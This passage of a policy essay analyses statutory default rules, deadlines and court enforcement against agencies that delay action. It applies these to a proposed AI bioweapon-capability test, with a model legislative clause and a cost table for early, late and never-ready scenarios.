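Congress used a different default for food labels in 1990. If the Food and Drug Administration did not finish its rules within 24 months, its draft would become binding. Magill (1995), in *Congressional Control over Agency Rulemaking*, found that this pushed the agency to settle key issues and strengthened its position against both food companies and other parts of the government. The same default would be risky for an AI test, because a draft with unknown error rates could become law when the deadline passed.

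Lipton (2026) argues in *Statutory Hammers* that defaults also discourage lawsuits. When a court strikes down an ordinary rule, companies usually face no rule at all, but if a strict default would replace it, winning could leave them worse off.

Lipton compares two parts of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. The act set strict mortgage standards that would take effect automatically if a new consumer agency did not issue its own rules within 18 months of opening. Lenders supplied extensive data, the agency adjusted its rules and nobody sued. For debit cards, Congress told the Federal Reserve to keep the fees that shops pay "reasonable and proportional" to costs, but set no default cap. The Federal Reserve proposed a limit of 12 cents per transaction but settled on 21 cents plus a small percentage. A court struck down the rule in 2025, and the case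 is now on appeal.

The mortgage case supports Lipton's argument better than the debit card case does. The lawsuits over card fees came from merchants who wanted a lower cap, not from banks trying to escape one, so they do not show that regulated companies sue whenever they have nothing to lose. A default cap might still have helped, because the Federal Reserve would have had less reason to fear a challenge from the banks.

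### Suing a regulator that does nothing

Section 706(1) of the US Administrative Procedure Act lets people ask a court to compel action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed", but only if the action is specific and compulsory. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the Interior Department began reviewing its environmental procedures in 2011, then did nothing more for over six years. A court refused to intervene because the law required the department to review its procedures but did not clearly require it to finish. An AI law that told a regulator to "keep the state of testing under review" could fail in the same way.

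If the law sets no deadline, most courts weigh several factors when deciding whether to order an agency to act, including the length of the delay and whether it threatens people's health. The Congressional Research Service describes one case in which a court tolerated a five-year delay over telephone charges and another in which three years was too long for a rule on a toxic gas in workplaces. A deadline makes an order more likely but does not guarantee one. The Food and Drug Administration repeatedly missed a 180-day deadline for deciding on generic drugs, yet a court declined to intervene for one manufacturer because that would only have moved its application ahead of the others.

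Even if a lawsuit succeeds, the court can order the agency to decide but cannot tell it what to decide, so an AI regulator could comply by announcing that the test was still not ready.

Deadlines also help agencies when other parts of the government delay them. In 1986 a court ruled that the White House budget office could not keep reviewing EPA's hazardous-waste rules past the deadlines Congress had set, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Environmental Defense Fund v. Thomas* (1986).

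Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows member states and EU institutions to sue an EU institution that fails to act. Private parties have a narrower right. Sweden used the article when the European Commission missed a 13 December 2013 deadline for scientific criteria to identify hormone-disrupting chemicals. The Commission had defended the delay with an argument similar to one that could be made for a readiness trigger. According to the Food Packaging Forum, the Commission's representative called the subject highly complex and said the decision needed "solid scientific grounds".

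The General Court of the European Union ruled for Sweden in December 2015, two years after the deadline. Its judgment, *By failing to adopt measures concerning the specification of scientific criteria* (2015), held that the Commission's obligation was "clear, precise and unconditional" and that neither scientific criticism nor the wish for an impact assessment excused missing the date. But the court could only declare that the Commission had broken the law, and the Commission did not adopt the criteria until September 2017.

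The AI Act's guidelines on high-risk systems were due in February 2026. A lawsuit over them that moved at the pace of Sweden's would produce a judgment in early 2028, after the rules the guidelines explain will have started in December 2027. The Commission's proposed trigger would have given a court even less to enforce, because it set no deadline for deciding whether the support for companies was adequate.

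### Making someone build the test

A court cannot create a test by ordering one, so the law should require a named public body to develop the test and give it money and a deadline, as Congress did for the fine-particle monitors.

Funding for a test has to last until the test is finished. A later budget can cut that funding, which would delay the duty without anyone voting to delay it. The Congressional Research Service mentions one law that withheld part of some offices' budgets until their agency issued a rule. That would be a poor penalty here, because the body responsible for the test needs staff and computing power to finish it.

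The body also needs access to the models, including versions with the safeguards switched off, and access should be compulsory from the first day. Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission demand access to general-purpose models to check compliance or investigate serious risks. Test developers need broader access because they have to try a method on many models, including harmless ones and older ones whose abilities are well known, to learn how often it is wrong.

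Developers reasonably worry that someone could steal or leak a model without safeguards. The law could let them host the tests on their own secure computers, provided they cannot see the secret tasks or choose which results to hand over. It should also set a time limit for granting access, because a developer could otherwise delay a test for months by arguing over security arrangements.

### A model clause

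The clause below applies these safeguards to the bioweapon duty. "The Institute" is a public testing body, and a separate regulator decides whether its test is ready. The dates and sums are only examples.

1. From 1 July 2027, developers must give the Institute access to their frontier models within 14 days of a request, including versions without safeguards. They must also run the best available biological tests and report the results.
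2. The Institute must build a test of how much a model helps an amateur make a biological weapon. It will receive $30 million a year and must publish the test and its error rates by 1 July 2029.
3. Every six months, the regulator must decide whether the test meets the criteria attached to this law. It must publish its reasons and, if the test is not ready, list what is missing.
4. Once the regulator finds the test ready, developers must put strict safeguards on every frontier model that the test flags. This duty starts six months after the finding or on 1 July 2030, whichever comes first.
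5. If the regulator has not found the test ready by 1 July 2030, developers must put strict safeguards on every frontier model until it does.
6. A developer that refuses access must put strict safeguards on all its frontier models immediately.
7. The regulator may give a developer one extension of up to six months, but only if the developer has already contracted for the safeguards and the delay is outside its control.
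8. A finding that the test is ready lasts one year. If the regulator does not renew it, developers must put strict safeguards on every new frontier model until a test is ready again.

The law would have to list the strict safeguards and limit them to measures shown to work against people trying to bypass them. Otherwise, point 5 could make every developer pay for safeguards that achieve little. If no safeguards met that standard, the legislature would have to choose between a weaker default and a halt to releases.

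Points 2 and 3 require specific actions by specific dates, so a court can enforce them. Point 5 means the public does not have to wait for the court.

### If the test is early, late or never ready

Suppose ten frontier models are on the market, strict safeguards cost $20 million a year per model, and a finished test would flag four of the ten. The costs below are for July 2027 to July 2032, assuming the regulator renews its finding each year.

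| | Early | Late | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator finds the test ready | 1 July 2028 | 1 January 2032 | No finding |
| Safeguards become compulsory | 1 January 2029, for four models | 1 July 2030, for all ten | 1 July 2030, for all ten |
| Cost of safeguards | $280 million | $340 million | $400 million |

In all three cases, the Institute would cost $150 million over the five years, on top of what developers spend on access and reporting.

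If the test is ready early, safeguards start 18 months before the long-stop date, and developers pay for them only on the models that need them. The main risk is that the test wrongly clears a dangerous model, which could then go on sale without strict safeguards. The error rates published under point 2 would show how serious that risk is.

If the test is late, the public goes three years without compulsory safeguards, although it gets the test results that developers report. Developers then spend $180 million protecting six models that eventually pass the test. Some of that money may prevent harm, since a model that passes is not necessarily safe.

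If the test is never ready, the default becomes permanent. Developers pay $200 million a year with no way to show that a particular model needs less protection, and a small developer might be unable to afford the safeguards. Under a readiness trigger with no long-stop date, developers would pay nothing for safeguards and the public would never get the protection.

### Whether this is still a readiness trigger

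Critics can object that a long-stop date turns a readiness trigger into a fixed date with an option to start early. They are largely right about timing. Anyone who believes that no safety duty should start without a working test should oppose point 5, because it lets a duty start without one.

But under this clause, the finding also determines which models need safeguards. Even if it came after the long-stop date, it would reduce the number of models covered from ten to four, saving developers $120 million a year. An ordinary fixed date would not bring this saving, so developers would have less reason to help finish the test.

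A legislature could make the default that applies until the test is ready less strict, as Congress did for hazardous waste in 1988 and 1989. Developers might have to certify that they had looked for stronger safeguards and could not practically add them. This would cost less than a strict default while the test was missing, but it would protect the public less and give developers less reason to help finish the test.

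A strict default also strengthens the incentive to lobby for a later date, and no legislature can stop its successors from granting one. Congress left the hazardous-waste deadlines in place, but in 1996 it exempted some wastes that lose their hazardous properties before disposal. Under point 3, legislators voting on a postponement would at least have the regulator's six-monthly account of what the test still lacked.
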